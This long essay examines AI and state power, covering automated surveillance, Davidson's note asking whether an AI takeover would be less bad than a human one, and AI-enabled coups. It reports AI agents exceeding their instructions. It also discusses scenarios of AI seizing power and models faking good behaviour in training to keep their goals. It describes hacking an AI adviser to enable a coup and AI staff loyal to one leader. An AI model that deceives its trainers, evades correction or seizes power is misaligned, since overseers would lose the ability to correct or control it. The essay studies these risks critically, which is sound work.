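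One objection is that John could still look at the footage if it exists. Political philosophers in the republican tradition think people are unfree when they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person leaves them alone. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. On this view, a government that stores everyone's messages and promises not to read them already dominates its citizens, because they depend on its continued goodwill.

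Private matching answers this objection well because the agency never gets the other passengers' records and so has no power to read them. The objection still applies to the freedom tag, which sends its recordings to a central store. Even if only a computer sees the data, whether automated watching leaves people at the government's mercy depends partly on whether engineers build the system so that officials could read it.

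Posner's view is also weaker when the machine does more than sift. Garfinkel mentions that cameras in some Chinese provinces recognised jaywalkers and fined them automatically. Perhaps no official learned who they were, but they still had to pay. People who know that software can punish them have reason to change their behaviour, even if no person is watching.

A machine that reveals very little data can also expose a great deal. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a post on LessWrong, cites a 2018 study in which a neural network guessed people's sexual orientation from dating photos with about 80 percent accuracy, while human judges scored 60 percent. The test used equal numbers of gay and straight people, so random guessing would have scored 50 percent, and critics argued that the network was mostly picking up on styling. Even so, a system that labeled each face with one word could do more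 harm than an officer who searched a thousand bags. The dog protects privacy because its trainers taught it to react to explosives, but a government could train software to react to something else.

### Software without a grudge

NSA staff used the slang term LOVEINT for spying on partners and exes. Garfinkel says something weird would have to happen for software to start doing that. Software can't be bribed either, so the dealers who buy call logs from Russian police officers could bribe only the people who maintain it.

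But Flock's cameras already read number plates automatically, and officers still used them to stalk women by searching the plate records. Automating the first look at the data does little good if thousands of officials can still search for any plate they like.

Macnish distinguishes two kinds of partly automated CCTV. In the "unblinkered" kind, software alerts the operator to suspicious behaviour, but the operator can still point the cameras anywhere. In the "blinkered" kind, the operator sees only what the software sends. The blinkered kind protects Jessica far better. Macnish preferred the unblinkered kind for most purposes because he thought the software of 2012 missed too much for operators to rely on it. He expected the balance to shift as the technology improved.

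Macnish doesn't want to remove the operator altogether, because a person can respond to an explanation or a plea, while software that controls access to a service may leave no room for either. He gives the example of a homeless person who cannot use the London Underground because the ticket system requires a card he cannot get. An attentive operator can also catch the software's mistakes. Macnish suggests that letting through a fair number of harmless false alarms might keep operators from approving everything they see.

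Software can also reflect its designers' prejudices, even though it has none of its own. *Unblinking Eyes* discusses a system for finding unattended luggage, which has to work out whether someone standing near a bag is with its owner, partly from how people move and how much space they leave between them. Those habits vary between places. One study found that pedestrians walked at an average of 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada. If the designers based the system only on observations of Western crowds, it might fail to recognise that two travellers from elsewhere were together, and send security guards to check their suitcase.

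Defenders reply that engineers can correct such a fault everywhere with one update, whereas retraining hundreds of prejudiced operators takes years. But someone has to notice the fault first. Until then, it affects every traveller who passes the cameras, while a prejudiced operator affects only the people on his own screens.

Some faults are hard to notice because the system seems to confirm its own results. *Can Algorithms Run Things Better Than Humans?* (Bailey, 2019) describes how police in Los Angeles used software to give people points based on criminal records, police interviews and other data. Officers looked for reasons, such as jaywalking, to stop people with high scores. They entered each stop into the system, which raised the person's score again and justified more suspicion.

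### Checking the rules and the searches

Garfinkel concedes that AI is often a black box but thinks the human brain is a worse one. Nobody can inspect a police officer's brain to see why he stopped a particular car. Auditors can often read a program's source code, and they have to examine it only once, even if the program makes millions of decisions. They can also measure how often the program is wrong. Officers search people on "reasonable suspicion", but nobody knows how often a given officer's suspicions are correct, so it is hard to have an informed argument about how many errors are too many.

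Bailey disagrees, arguing that citizens can scrutinise and understand an official's motives, while increasingly complex algorithms put decisions beyond public oversight. Each view is right about some systems. A rule that flags a driver who isn't the registered owner fits on one line, and anyone can see what is wrong with it. An AI model trained on millions of examples has no such line to read, and reading its source code reveals little about what it will do.

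Governments also have a reason to keep even simple rules secret, since criminals who know them can get around them. Garfinkel's answer, citing 2016 work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Roughly, an agency first publishes a kind of sealed digital envelope containing its rule, so that it cannot later swap the rule for another. Each time it makes a decision, it publishes a proof that the decision follows from the rule, which the public can check without seeing the rule itself. The agency may also be able to prove that the rule has certain properties, such as a precisely defined kind of fairness.

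This would catch an official who quietly made an exception for a friend. A court or a committee of legislators would still have to see and approve the contents of the envelope, because this check would not detect a bad rule.

Logs likewise help only if someone reads them, as the "la la la la" searches in Norfolk showed. Still, the logs later allowed Flock's audit tool to expose so many officers, and a force with paper files would have had little to audit. This part of the case for machines holds up well, at least for abuses that the authorities want to find.

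### Would there be less intrusion overall?

The conclusion that automation reduces intrusion assumes that the government runs roughly the same searches as before. Total intrusion depends on both how many people it searches and how much it learns about each. If software made each search a hundred times less revealing but the government searched a hundred times as many people, total intrusion would not fall.

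*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* expects something like this. It starts with the AI company Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for bulk surveillance of Americans, which angered the US Department of War. The post notes that cost has always helped to limit searches. Police in Los Angeles don't check everyone's phone records after each murder, because they would waste most of their time on uninvolved people. If AI could do the work for pennies, it might make sense to check a hundred times as many records.

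The author thinks fears of terrorism and war will lead governments to adopt mass surveillance anyway, and that other uses will follow. He wants people whose job is to catch those who misuse it, and laws that match how people actually behave, since perfect enforcement of a speed limit that everyone breaks would be intolerable. Several commenters are less willing to accept mass surveillance. One doesn't trust most governments, especially the American one, to use the technology sanely, and another thinks safety is merely an excuse for taking more power.

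Garfinkel thinks AI has almost certainly reduced people's privacy from institutions so far and will probably keep doing so in the near term. He is optimistic about what could happen in the long run if private computation becomes practical and governments choose to use it. That claim is weaker than the argument's conclusion, and more believable. Better technology makes it possible to get the same security with less intrusion, but a legislature would have to stop the government from conducting more searches as a result.

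### Someone still writes the watchlist

Now suppose the agency replaces its 1,000 violent suspects with 1,000 journalists and protest organisers. The arithmetic works as before. The railway learns that the watchlist has 1,000 entries, and the agency learns which of these people took a train. No official has taken a bribe or looked up a former partner, the log records one authorised search, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the software had followed its rule.

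This is the hardest objection to the case for machines, because every safeguard can work perfectly and still serve the wrong purpose. Private matching may make things worse. When the police had to show the railway a list of names, a clerk might have recognised a well-known reporter and called a lawyer or a newspaper. Scrambling the names prevents the clerk from selling the list, but she also can't object to names she can't read. Fewer people now have to cooperate knowingly, which concentrates power in whoever draws up the list.

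Bailey recounts an example of the problem from Nick Harkaway's novel *Gnomon*, in which Britain has a surveillance system called the Witness, with over 500 million cameras, microphones and other sensors. No human sees the data first, and impartial algorithms act only when public safety requires it. A secret group turns out to have been interfering with the algorithms' decisions, supposedly to maintain order. The novel shows how a public that trusted the machine's impartiality might stop asking who controlled it, though it isn't evidence that this would happen.

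Engineers can design the system to include the missing objector. A judge could read the names, check that each had a lawful basis, and sign the scrambled entries, and the railway's software could reject any entry without a signature. The clerk still couldn't sell the list, but someone outside the agency would have read it. Bostrom's requirement that several independent bodies give permission is a broader version of the same idea. He also says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But someone has to decide which acts those are, and a judge who signs every entry without checking it adds no more protection than one who signs every warrant that way.

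A defender of automation can fairly answer that people have to write watchlists under any system. Having human administrators did not stop the Stasi or Battalion 601 from drawing up theirs. Automation would at least get rid of thousands of smaller abuses and leave outsiders one document to check, which is easier than supervising 140,000 people who can run searches.

I find that answer persuasive for a country in which a court can demand the list and strike names off it.

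Where no court can protect a journalist, automation would protect her from a clerk who wanted to sell her travel records, but not from the minister who had put her on a watchlist. It would also remove any clerk who might have warned her.

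## The case that rule by an AI could be less bad than rule by a person

If the danger is that a minister decides who goes on the watchlist, one radical answer is to put no human in charge. Under AI rule, no human could order the system to follow a journalist, because it would not take orders from humans at all. Davidson comes closest to defending this argument, though only indirectly, in his note comparing human and AI takeovers.

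Davidson doesn't claim much certainty. When he posted the note on LessWrong in January 2025, he called it rough and doubted he would have time to tidy it up. At the time he leaned towards "preferring AI even conditional on takeover". In the May 2025 version, he leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be "less bad", a wording that is harder to mistake for a recommendation.

### What training rewards

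The argument starts with Davidson's view that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, while today's AI models are patient, honest and kind. He attributes the difference to what each has gained from behaving badly. Evolution favoured people who were selfish or cruel when it benefited them. Upbringing corrects some of this, but parents and police can't read minds or watch all the time, so people learn what they can get away with. The police chief in Braselton, for example, got the information he wanted from every search for his ex-girlfriend until someone caught him.

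AI developers have more control over what they reward than parents do. A model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, some of it malicious. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kinds they rate highly. Developers can record everything the model does, monitor some of its reasoning, and reward good conduct far more often than any parent could. To teach a model not to help a police chief stalk his ex-wife, they could train it on ten thousand versions of the request and reward it for refusing.

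A small revision to Davidson's note shows the weakest point in this argument. In January, he wrote that developers reward AI systems only for "being" nice and helpful. By May, he had changed "being" to "appearing", which is more accurate, because the people who rate an answer can't see why the model gave it. He also accepts that as AI systems become more capable than people, developers may increasingly reward them for making their work look better than it is. He hopes that developers can bootstrap, presumably by using systems they can still check to help them check more capable ones.

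Some evidence on how models behave comes from experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, collected by a commenter on Davidson's note. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human players. But results varied between models. GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent who had betrayed it once. In a game about donating to other players, agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet formed cooperative communities, while those running on GPT-4o ended up giving each other nothing.

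These models are several generations old. The commenter also pointed out that the models had nothing at stake and no use for any money they won, so the experiments are weak evidence of what an AI system would do if it ruled a country.

### Is the niceness an act?

Another commenter on Davidson's note thought that Claude was only playing a nice character, and compared it to an alien who has landed on Earth and realised that people will kill it unless it behaves. Someone else asked for evidence, and wanted to know whether Claude would stop being nice if researchers tricked it into believing that it had taken over the world. They also asked in what sense the niceness would be a role if Claude never stepped out of it. The first commenter conceded that the current Claude would probably go on being nice, but expected any system capable of ruling the world to be very different.

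That concession doesn't solve the main problem. A system's good behaviour in familiar situations is evidence of how it will behave in other familiar situations, but its developers could only have simulated one in which it had just taken over the world. AI agents with far less power have already exceeded their instructions in several incidents in 2026.

Another objection in the discussion of Davidson's note would, if correct, weaken his comparison with evolution the most. The objection is that a sufficiently capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because behaving well would keep training from changing those goals. Kind and ruthless systems would then earn the same rewards. Ten thousand examples of refusing the police chief would teach the system what its trainers wanted to see, but might not change what it would do once the trainers had lost control of it.

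One commenter was optimistic because AI companies have a reason to train their models carefully. Chain restaurants often have better customer service than independent restaurants because they have more reputation to lose, and an AI company with millions of copies of its model in use has even more at stake. But this incentive offers no protection after a takeover, when customers can no longer go elsewhere.

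### Who would seize the world?

A person or AI system that seizes power is unlikely to be average, so the comparison can't be settled by asking whether the average AI system would be kinder than the average person. Davidson expects a person who seized power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, the psychologists' term for narcissism, ruthless manipulation and a lack of empathy. Such a person might also be vengeful or sadistic. An AI system with strange goals might treat people as obstacles, but it would have no obvious reason to want them to suffer. This matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that some lives are worse than death, and one commenter said that being killed by an AI could be preferable to living under certain humans.

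How ruthless a human ruler is may depend on how he gets control. A commenter on Davidson's note imagined an AI company that locks up its most powerful model but fails to protect it from theft. Whoever ended up with the model would be willing and able to break into a large company or a government. If security is good, the people in control may be more ordinary, which would weaken the case for preferring an AI takeover.

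Davidson also suggests that a dictator might improve, because someone who already rules the world and has plenty of everything has less to gain from mistreating people than someone still trying to get ahead. Ambitious people often do terrible things to advance, as the officers of Argentina's Battalion 601 did for their careers.

This is reassuring only if the cruelty was a means to something else. Two commenters on Davidson's note, who disagreed about much else, agreed that once humans have food and shelter, their wants are mostly about other humans. A ruler may want to be loved, or may want everyone to cower. Wealth and security would not satisfy a ruler who wanted people to cower, and surveillance would help him make sure everyone was still afraid.

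Human rulers are also more likely than an AI to make catastrophic mistakes. Davidson mentions threats and commitments, where a ruler might vow to start a war unless a rival backs down, and then feel bound to start it. He also worries that a human would mishandle the kind of destructive invention Bostrom describes. An AI able to seize the world would have to be extremely capable, so he expects it to avoid blunders on that scale.

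He calls this a very big deal, but it seems to be one of the weaker parts of the argument. He acknowledges that a human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by following AI advice. Competence also helps only if the ruler's aims are tolerable. Incompetent dictators sometimes lose power through their own errors, so people living under a ruler with terrible aims would have reason to hope for such errors.

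### How the better group can produce the worse ruler

Davidson takes seriously an argument against his own conclusion. He expects AI systems to have better values than people on average, but he is much less sure what those values will be. That uncertainty matters because it may be that only the AI systems with the worst values would take over.

Suppose we score every possible ruler by how good a future they would create. A 10 means a wonderful future, a 0 means one worth nothing, and a negative score means one worse than nothing. In a made-up example with ten possible people and ten possible AI systems, assume that any of them scoring below 4 is bad enough to seize power.

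| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 0, 2, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 |
| Average of all ten | 5 | 7 |
| Scores below 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Average of those below 4 | 3 | 1 |

If we picked a ruler at random, we should pick from the AI systems, because they score 7 on average and people score 5. But if we know that the ruler seized power, we should hope it was a person, because people who seize power average 3 and AI systems that do so average 1. The AI systems' scores are more spread out than people's, so the worst AI systems are worse than the worst people.

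The ten AI systems can stand for ten ways a single system might turn out, since no one knows much about what future training will produce.

Davidson then says that a cut-off based on values is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends more on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom than on what they would do with the world. Anyone who cares only about results has a reason to take over, even if the results they want are admirable, because power would help them achieve those results. An AI system's corrigibility, its willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, is mainly what stops it from seizing power.

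So an AI system might seize power because its developers failed to make it corrigible, even though they partly succeeded in giving it good values. In the example, the two AI systems without scruples might be the ones that score 2 and 8, and their average of 5 again puts them ahead of the two people. Davidson thinks a takeover would be strong evidence that a system wasn't corrigible but only moderate evidence that its values were bad.

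The result is just as sensitive to which people are in the example. If a sadist who scores −5 replaces one of the two people who score 3, the average for all ten falls only from 5 to 4.2, but the average for the two who seize power falls from 3 to −1, below the original AI average of 1.

Changing one or two cases out of ten can therefore reverse the ranking, and nobody knows the real scores. Davidson's graph has the same limitation. He drew the curves and the cut-off to illustrate the reasoning, and he offers no data on people who seize power. He thinks that learning of a takeover should, on balance, make us more worried about the AI than we were before, but not enough to change his overall leaning.

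### Would its goals make sense to us?

Much of the spread in the AI scores comes from the possibility that an AI system would care about something that has no value to people. Davidson finds this unlikely. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems learn, so an AI system's goals would probably be recognisable to people. He also expects those goals to be broadly good, since developers will try hard to make them so.

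A critic on LessWrong replied that trained systems routinely learn goals their trainers never intended. One well-known example is a system that learned to spot measuring rulers instead of tumours. But this example doesn't show that AI goals will be alien, because a measuring ruler is a human concept. Another commenter made nearly this point, and the critic accepted it but suspected that the mistaken goals of more complex systems would be harder to put into human terms.

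The example does count against the more important half of Davidson's claim, though. A goal can be easy to understand and still be useless or dangerous. If an AI ruler cared only about keeping every street free of suspicious behaviour, people would understand what it was doing but might still be afraid to leave the house.

### Training for success instead of kindness

Davidson's comparison relies on how current models behave, and he warns against projecting that behaviour too far into the future. Developers are running out of internet text, so he expects much of the later training to use tasks such as games and programming, scored by software. This would reward drives such as making progress every minute, using resources well, and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. An AI ruler with those drives might make the world very well organised but mostly worthless.

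Davidson expects some training in kindness to remain, so he thinks even a system like this would probably create a good deal of value, though much less than it could have. The mix might depend on the job, since developers would have more reason to train an AI counsellor to be considerate than one that manages freight. He doesn't discuss surveillance, but software that sorts footage without talking to the people in it looks more like the freight manager.

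He proposes changing the training. A programming agent could work in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and people could sometimes judge how it had treated them as well as whether its code ran. He thinks an agent trained this way would be less likely to seize power and would rule better if it did.

Some of Davidson's readers doubt that this would be enough, and several argue that it depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, an AI system that took over might well be nicer than a human who did. But a takeover when alignment is hard would mean that companies had kept building more powerful systems without knowing how to control their goals, and the system that won could have almost any goals. The commenter who introduced this distinction thought Davidson would be right if developers stayed with the methods behind earlier chatbots, but expected them to rely much more on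 rewarding outcomes. Someone asked whether the difficulty of alignment affects only the chance of a takeover, and not how bad it would be. The reply was that it affects both, because the methods that fail to prevent a takeover are also supposed to give the system decent values.

Davidson's case depends on training that fails to make a system obey but succeeds in making it kind, and this is probably the main crux. Training could fail this way, but he gives little reason to think it usually does.

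### Which takeover could people recover from?

Another objection is that an AI system is more likely than a human ruler to kill everyone. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many goals that an AI system might have would be easier to achieve if no people could interfere.

One of Davidson's commenters disputed the comparison, arguing that no human has ever been powerful enough not to need other people. Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered millions, but he needed their cooperation. With machines to do their work, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity and kept the rest powerless, which the commenter considered morally close to extinction. The critic answered that the difference was enormous, because survivors might one day build something better.

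Other commenters added that human rulers grow old, need company and sometimes change their minds, and that their heirs may be kinder. Even a terrible dictatorship might then give way to something decent. But a ruler with advanced AI would surely ask it how to stay in power, and its advice might include ways to live much longer and guard against assassins. One person thought that people who lived far enough away might be left in peace, but another replied that a determined ruler would leave no one out of reach.

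The chance of recovery is a good reason to prefer a human dictator, but that chance shrinks as his AI improves. If he can use AI to make his regime permanent, his subjects lose most of the advantage of having a human ruler.

### One takeover can lead to the other

A human takeover could also make an AI takeover easier, though the comparison treats the two as alternatives. Someone who plans to seize a country with AI has to give it control of weapons, communications or government offices. Human staff could normally watch the system for disobedience, but the plotter can't give many people access to it because most would oppose the coup. The plotter therefore has to trust the AI when it has the best opportunity to take power for itself.

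If the coup succeeds and the AI hands control to the plotter, that might be a good sign about its alignment, since a system with goals of its own could have kept power. It might also mean only that he is still useful to it. A human president can sign treaties and reassure foreign governments, so an AI system might leave him in office for years before it stopped following his orders. Until then, he and everyone else might be unable to tell whether he or the AI had taken power.

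This weakens the practical case for choosing between them. Even someone who is sure that a human dictator would be better than an AI one shouldn't help the human, because doing so might help an AI take power. Someone with the opposite preference has no reason to worry less about AI systems escaping human control, because Davidson's ranking depends on which systems escape.

### Less bad than a dictator

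Davidson describes an AI takeover as a serious risk, and his note doesn't suggest that anyone should arrange one. He argues only that AI rule could be less bad than a dictator's, which is a very low standard, and he doesn't compare it with democracy. Some readers aren't convinced even of that, including one who thought a human takeover would probably be better, though with significant uncertainty.

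His question also leaves out most of what might happen. In the discussion of Davidson's note, a sympathetic commenter pointed out that a government, rather than one person, might control advanced AI, and was not confident that control by the US government would turn out well either. This extends the doubt about human control to governments, but it also shows how little we can conclude about human control from the behaviour of the worst individual.

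The same discussion included one proposal to choose AI rule deliberately. A commenter who had started saying "Claude for President" suggested an AI guardian with a fixed term, after which humanity could choose a different model or end the arrangement. Others doubted that a system that kept learning would stay trustworthy for long. The commenter agreed and suggested appointing one that couldn't change, so that power could not corrupt it.

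A fixed system would avoid one of the oldest problems with human rulers. But it would also apply any mistake its developers had made, for instance about which kinds of protest count as a threat, to everyone until the end of its term. People would keep a form of final authority if they could still remove the system at that point. Otherwise, only the system itself could enforce the limit on its term.

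## The case that officials restrain rulers and AI would remove the restraint

An AI guardian with a fixed term would take orders from nobody. Most writers who worry about concentrated power fear a different arrangement, in which a large AI staff takes its orders from one person. Davidson has made this case too, and at much greater length than his note on takeovers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The part of their argument that concerns officials has five premises:

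1. Every ruler, even a dictator, depends on the work of many people.
2. Some of those people refuse orders they think are wrong, stall, or tell outsiders.
3. AI could do their work.
4. Developers could give that AI a singular loyalty to one leader.
5. Leaders have a motive to demand this, and often the authority.

If all five are true, a leader who automates the state needs far fewer people to cooperate.

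Few people dispute that rulers need staff. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own views, notes in his Windows on Theory post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that one percent of East Germans served as informants, in addition to the Stasi's full-time employees. The claim that staff sometimes refuse orders needs more scrutiny. If officials always obeyed, replacing them with obedient AI would not remove any restraint.

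### One night at a Berlin border crossing

East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in the world, and its government still lost control of its border in one evening. Harald Jäger, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge of passport control at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin. He had served in the army, the border police and the Stasi, and in KALW's *The Man Who Disobeyed His Boss And Opened The Berlin Wall* (2014) he recalls cheering when the Wall went up.

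At 6.50 p.m. on 9 November 1989, Günter Schabowski, a member of the ruling party's Politburo, announced new travel rules at a televised press conference. A journalist asked when they would take effect, and he mistakenly answered "immediately". Jäger saw this on television in his canteen and rang his superior, who called the announcement nonsense and told him to send people away.

Chronik der Mauer's *Chronicle 1989*, an hour-by-hour record, shows how quickly that order became useless. At 8.15 the police counted 80 people at three crossings, and the guards had instructions to put them off until the next day. By 9.30 between 500 and 1,000 people were at Bornholmer Strasse alone, and the Stasi decided to relieve the pressure by letting them through gradually. Jäger had orders to let out some of the rowdier ones and stamp their passports so that they could not return.

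This only made the crowd more excited. Time's *Nov. 9, 1989* describes Jäger shouting at his guards to ask whether he should order them to shoot. At 11.30, despite orders not to let more people through, he told them to stop all checks and raise the barrier. He estimates that more than 20,000 people crossed.

The guards at Bornholmer Strasse therefore obeyed their commander, who disobeyed his superiors. But the leadership he defied was not clear or united. *The Man Who Opened the Berlin Wall* (Kucharz 2009) emphasises that Jäger asked for guidance and eventually realised that he would get none. Jäger says that the crowd opened the Wall, and that he would never have given the order without the press conference.

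Other officers held back that night. At 12.20 a.m., the army put the Berlin border regiments, about 12,000 soldiers, on alert. When no further orders came, the regiments' commanders called off the alert on their own responsibility.

A month earlier in Leipzig, the authorities had prepared to stop a demonstration by force but let about 70,000 people march. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the conductor Kurt Masur had called three senior Communists to his home and warned them that shooting into the crowd could start a civil war. The police withdrew to the side streets. People later argued over how much credit belonged to Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security.

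Leaders had their own reasons for restraint that autumn. Hertle's *The Fall of the Wall* draws on East German archives and about 200 interviews. He found that the head of state planning had warned that the country faced insolvency by 1991, and that the Politburo's economists wanted to borrow billions more from West Germany. Violent repression would have ended any hope of a loan. Since July, the leadership had also been unable to count on Soviet troops to put down unrest.

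These pressures would have affected a government with AI staff too, so brave officials are only part of the reason East Germany collapsed. But an automated barrier that only the colonel could raise would have stayed down at 11.30, and more people might have been hurt.

### How many people have to refuse?

Davidson and colleagues give the Saturday Night Massacre as their example of officials refusing orders. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening.

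The two refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but they were public. The outcry forced him to accept another special prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. If the Justice Department had consisted of software that obeyed the president, he would not have needed to find an official willing to carry out his order, as Bork was, and no resignations would have alerted the public.

One person can expose a secret even when most of their colleagues keep quiet. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Barak suggests that the public might never have heard about the NSA's overreach without Snowden.

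A simple calculation shows why the size of the staff matters. Suppose that everyone who knows about an illegal programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, and that they all decide independently. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one of them talks is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 1,000 people, it is about 63 percent. With ten people, it is about 1 percent.

The numbers are made up, and real officials influence one another. A single arrest, for example, can frighten a whole office into silence. But a ruler who cuts the staff from 1,000 to ten is much safer from leaks, even if the ten are no more loyal than the people he dismissed.

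Using a thousand copies of an AI model would not restore the risk that some official refuses an illegal order, because identical copies with the same instructions would probably make the same choice. If one copy obeyed, the others probably would too. This uniformity could also work against the ruler, since a model that refused the order might refuse it in every office, leaving him no more compliant copy to turn to.

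Officials and soldiers can also frustrate an order by carrying it out half-heartedly. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, gives the example of South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Lawmakers and parliamentary staff barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pointed it at her, but he backed down after she asked whether he was ashamed of himself.

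The soldiers obeyed the order to go to the assembly, but they did not fire on unarmed people to take control of it. Tokson argues that automated forces would feel no shame and would do whatever their commander told them. That is true of machines built to obey without question, but governments may not build them that way.

### Soldiers who want to be on the winning side

Soldiers may hold back for reasons other than conscience. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* argues that most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when they all expect it to succeed. Davidson explains this argument, which he finds fairly compelling, in his interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

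Suppose a general has the support of a tenth of the army. His troops seize the radio station and a few important buildings, and he announces that the senior commanders are behind him. Officers elsewhere may hate him, but they hear nobody contradict him and don't want to be the only ones to resist. Their silence convinces other officers, and soon his claim is close to true. Another common tactic is to invite the top commanders to a meeting, tell them they have all agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

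This helps explain how 60 soldiers could depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. It also suggests that an army of decent people may offer little protection if none of them knows what the others will do.

The same mechanism can protect a democracy. Davidson says that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too. A president would find it hard to get their help with a coup, because each soldier would expect the rest to refuse.

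Automating part of an army could weaken that protection. Davidson thinks it would be enough for a coup if a tenth of the AI systems secretly obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Even an army of human soldiers could be at risk. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell everyone at the same time that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Generals could then stand aside even if none of them wanted the coup to succeed.

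### The people who obeyed

Guards had kept the Wall closed for 28 years before that night at Bornholmer Strasse. Historians in Potsdam count 136 people killed at the Wall, including some guards and bystanders. Jäger insists that border guards never had orders to shoot people for crossing illegally and could use lethal force only if they felt their lives were in danger. But East German rules reproduced by German History in Documents and Images allowed border forces to fire to stop certain people from escaping, on a superior's order or on their own decision. The state gave medals and publicity to guards who killed would-be escapees.

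Other governments have easily found people to do worse. Argentina's Battalion 601 filled its posts with officers who kidnapped and killed to save their careers. In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed protesters on a large scale. Some members may have refused, but enough obeyed to carry out the killings.

It is hard to tell from such cases how often officials refuse orders. Writers tend to remember the officer who refused and forget the thousands who obeyed, which makes refusal look more common than it is. But a ruler who expects his officers to refuse an order may never give it, and historians have no way to count those cases. The threat of refusal could therefore restrain rulers more than historians can tell from the record.

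Officials may be more likely to refuse orders when the ruler already looks weak. East Germany was nearly bankrupt in 1989, Nixon was under investigation, and Yoon's opponents controlled the assembly. But Iran's security forces killed protesters while the government faced mass unrest, so this is not a general rule.

Human officials thus cannot be relied on to stop a particular atrocity. But some do refuse, and a few refusals by officials in key positions have changed history. A ruler who could do without officials would no longer face the risk of refusal.

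### A tax agency staffed by AI

In his main example, Barak imagines that AI has replaced the staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. The agency's leaders could then order investigations of their political enemies on a large scale. The example does not require robot soldiers or genius-level AI, and Barak thinks current models are arguably at or near the point where they could do much of the staff's work.

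Suppose the head of the tax agency orders audits of 5,000 people who have given money to the opposition. Human auditors might recognise some of the names and work out together what they have in common. Their bosses might also refuse to carry out the order. In 1972 the Nixon White House gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, and with his support locked it in a safe.

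The head of the agency could instead have software split the list into 5,000 tasks, each assigned to an AI agent. Each agent would get one person's tax records and an instruction to audit them, but would not see the list. It would check the income and deductions and report any errors.

Barak's most important point is that this could happen even if every agent were aligned. Checking whether one taxpayer has declared all her income is legal. The abuse lies in how the agency's head chose the names, which an agent that sees only one file may be unable to discover. A human auditor may notice from the news that the people he is investigating all belong to the same party, but an AI agent may know nothing beyond its task. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems tend to have less context than people and are easier to fool, because whoever runs them can give them false information.

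Nobody running the audits would have to invent anything, because a careful enough search of 5,000 people's finances will turn up mistakes. Tokson describes a similar problem in policing, where pervasive surveillance might give the police grounds to arrest almost anyone for something minor, such as jaywalking. They could then choose their targets for political reasons. Governments often don't fully use their legal powers because they lack the staff, and AI could do that work.

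The example has a weakness, because a human agency can also divide work so finely that nobody understands its purpose. An AI agent given the whole list and a random sample of other taxpayers could probably detect the political pattern much faster than a person. Barak himself thinks AI can expand oversight as well as surveillance. But someone would have to give an agent the list and tell it to look for bias, and the head of the agency would have a strong reason not to.

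### How much of the state could AI replace?

Auditing tax returns is far easier to automate than fighting a war. Davidson and colleagues base their argument on AI that surpasses top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say such AI was well beyond the systems available when they published their report in April 2025.

They also estimate how large an AI workforce might be. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of what a human brain does range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run:

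- at the low end, 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶, or one million workers;
- at the high end, 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion workers.

These workers could also run all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. That would make the workforce equivalent to roughly 5 million to 50 billion people.

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest because scientists know so little about how much computation the brain performs. The calculation also assumes that AI will match the brain's efficiency, which may not happen by 2030 or at all. But if it does, even the lowest figure would be many times the workforce of the Manhattan Project.

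A ruler wouldn't have to replace all his staff. If AI audited the taxes and searched the footage, he could keep human teachers and doctors without giving them much power over him. He would mainly need to replace the people who could block or expose his attempts to control everyone else. Many of them work at desks, so their jobs may be easier to automate than a soldier's.

### Would AI staff obey the leader?

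Davidson and colleagues concede that AI systems "won't be slavishly loyal to institutional leaders by default". They expect pressure to make AI follow laws and ethical norms, especially in governments and armies, where many people will be watching.

AI staff that put the law first might restrain a ruler better than people do, because they would have no career to protect and no family for the police to threaten. An IRS run by such systems could refuse every political audit it recognised. The argument that AI would remove the restraint on rulers therefore depends on leaders overcoming the pressure to make AI follow the law.

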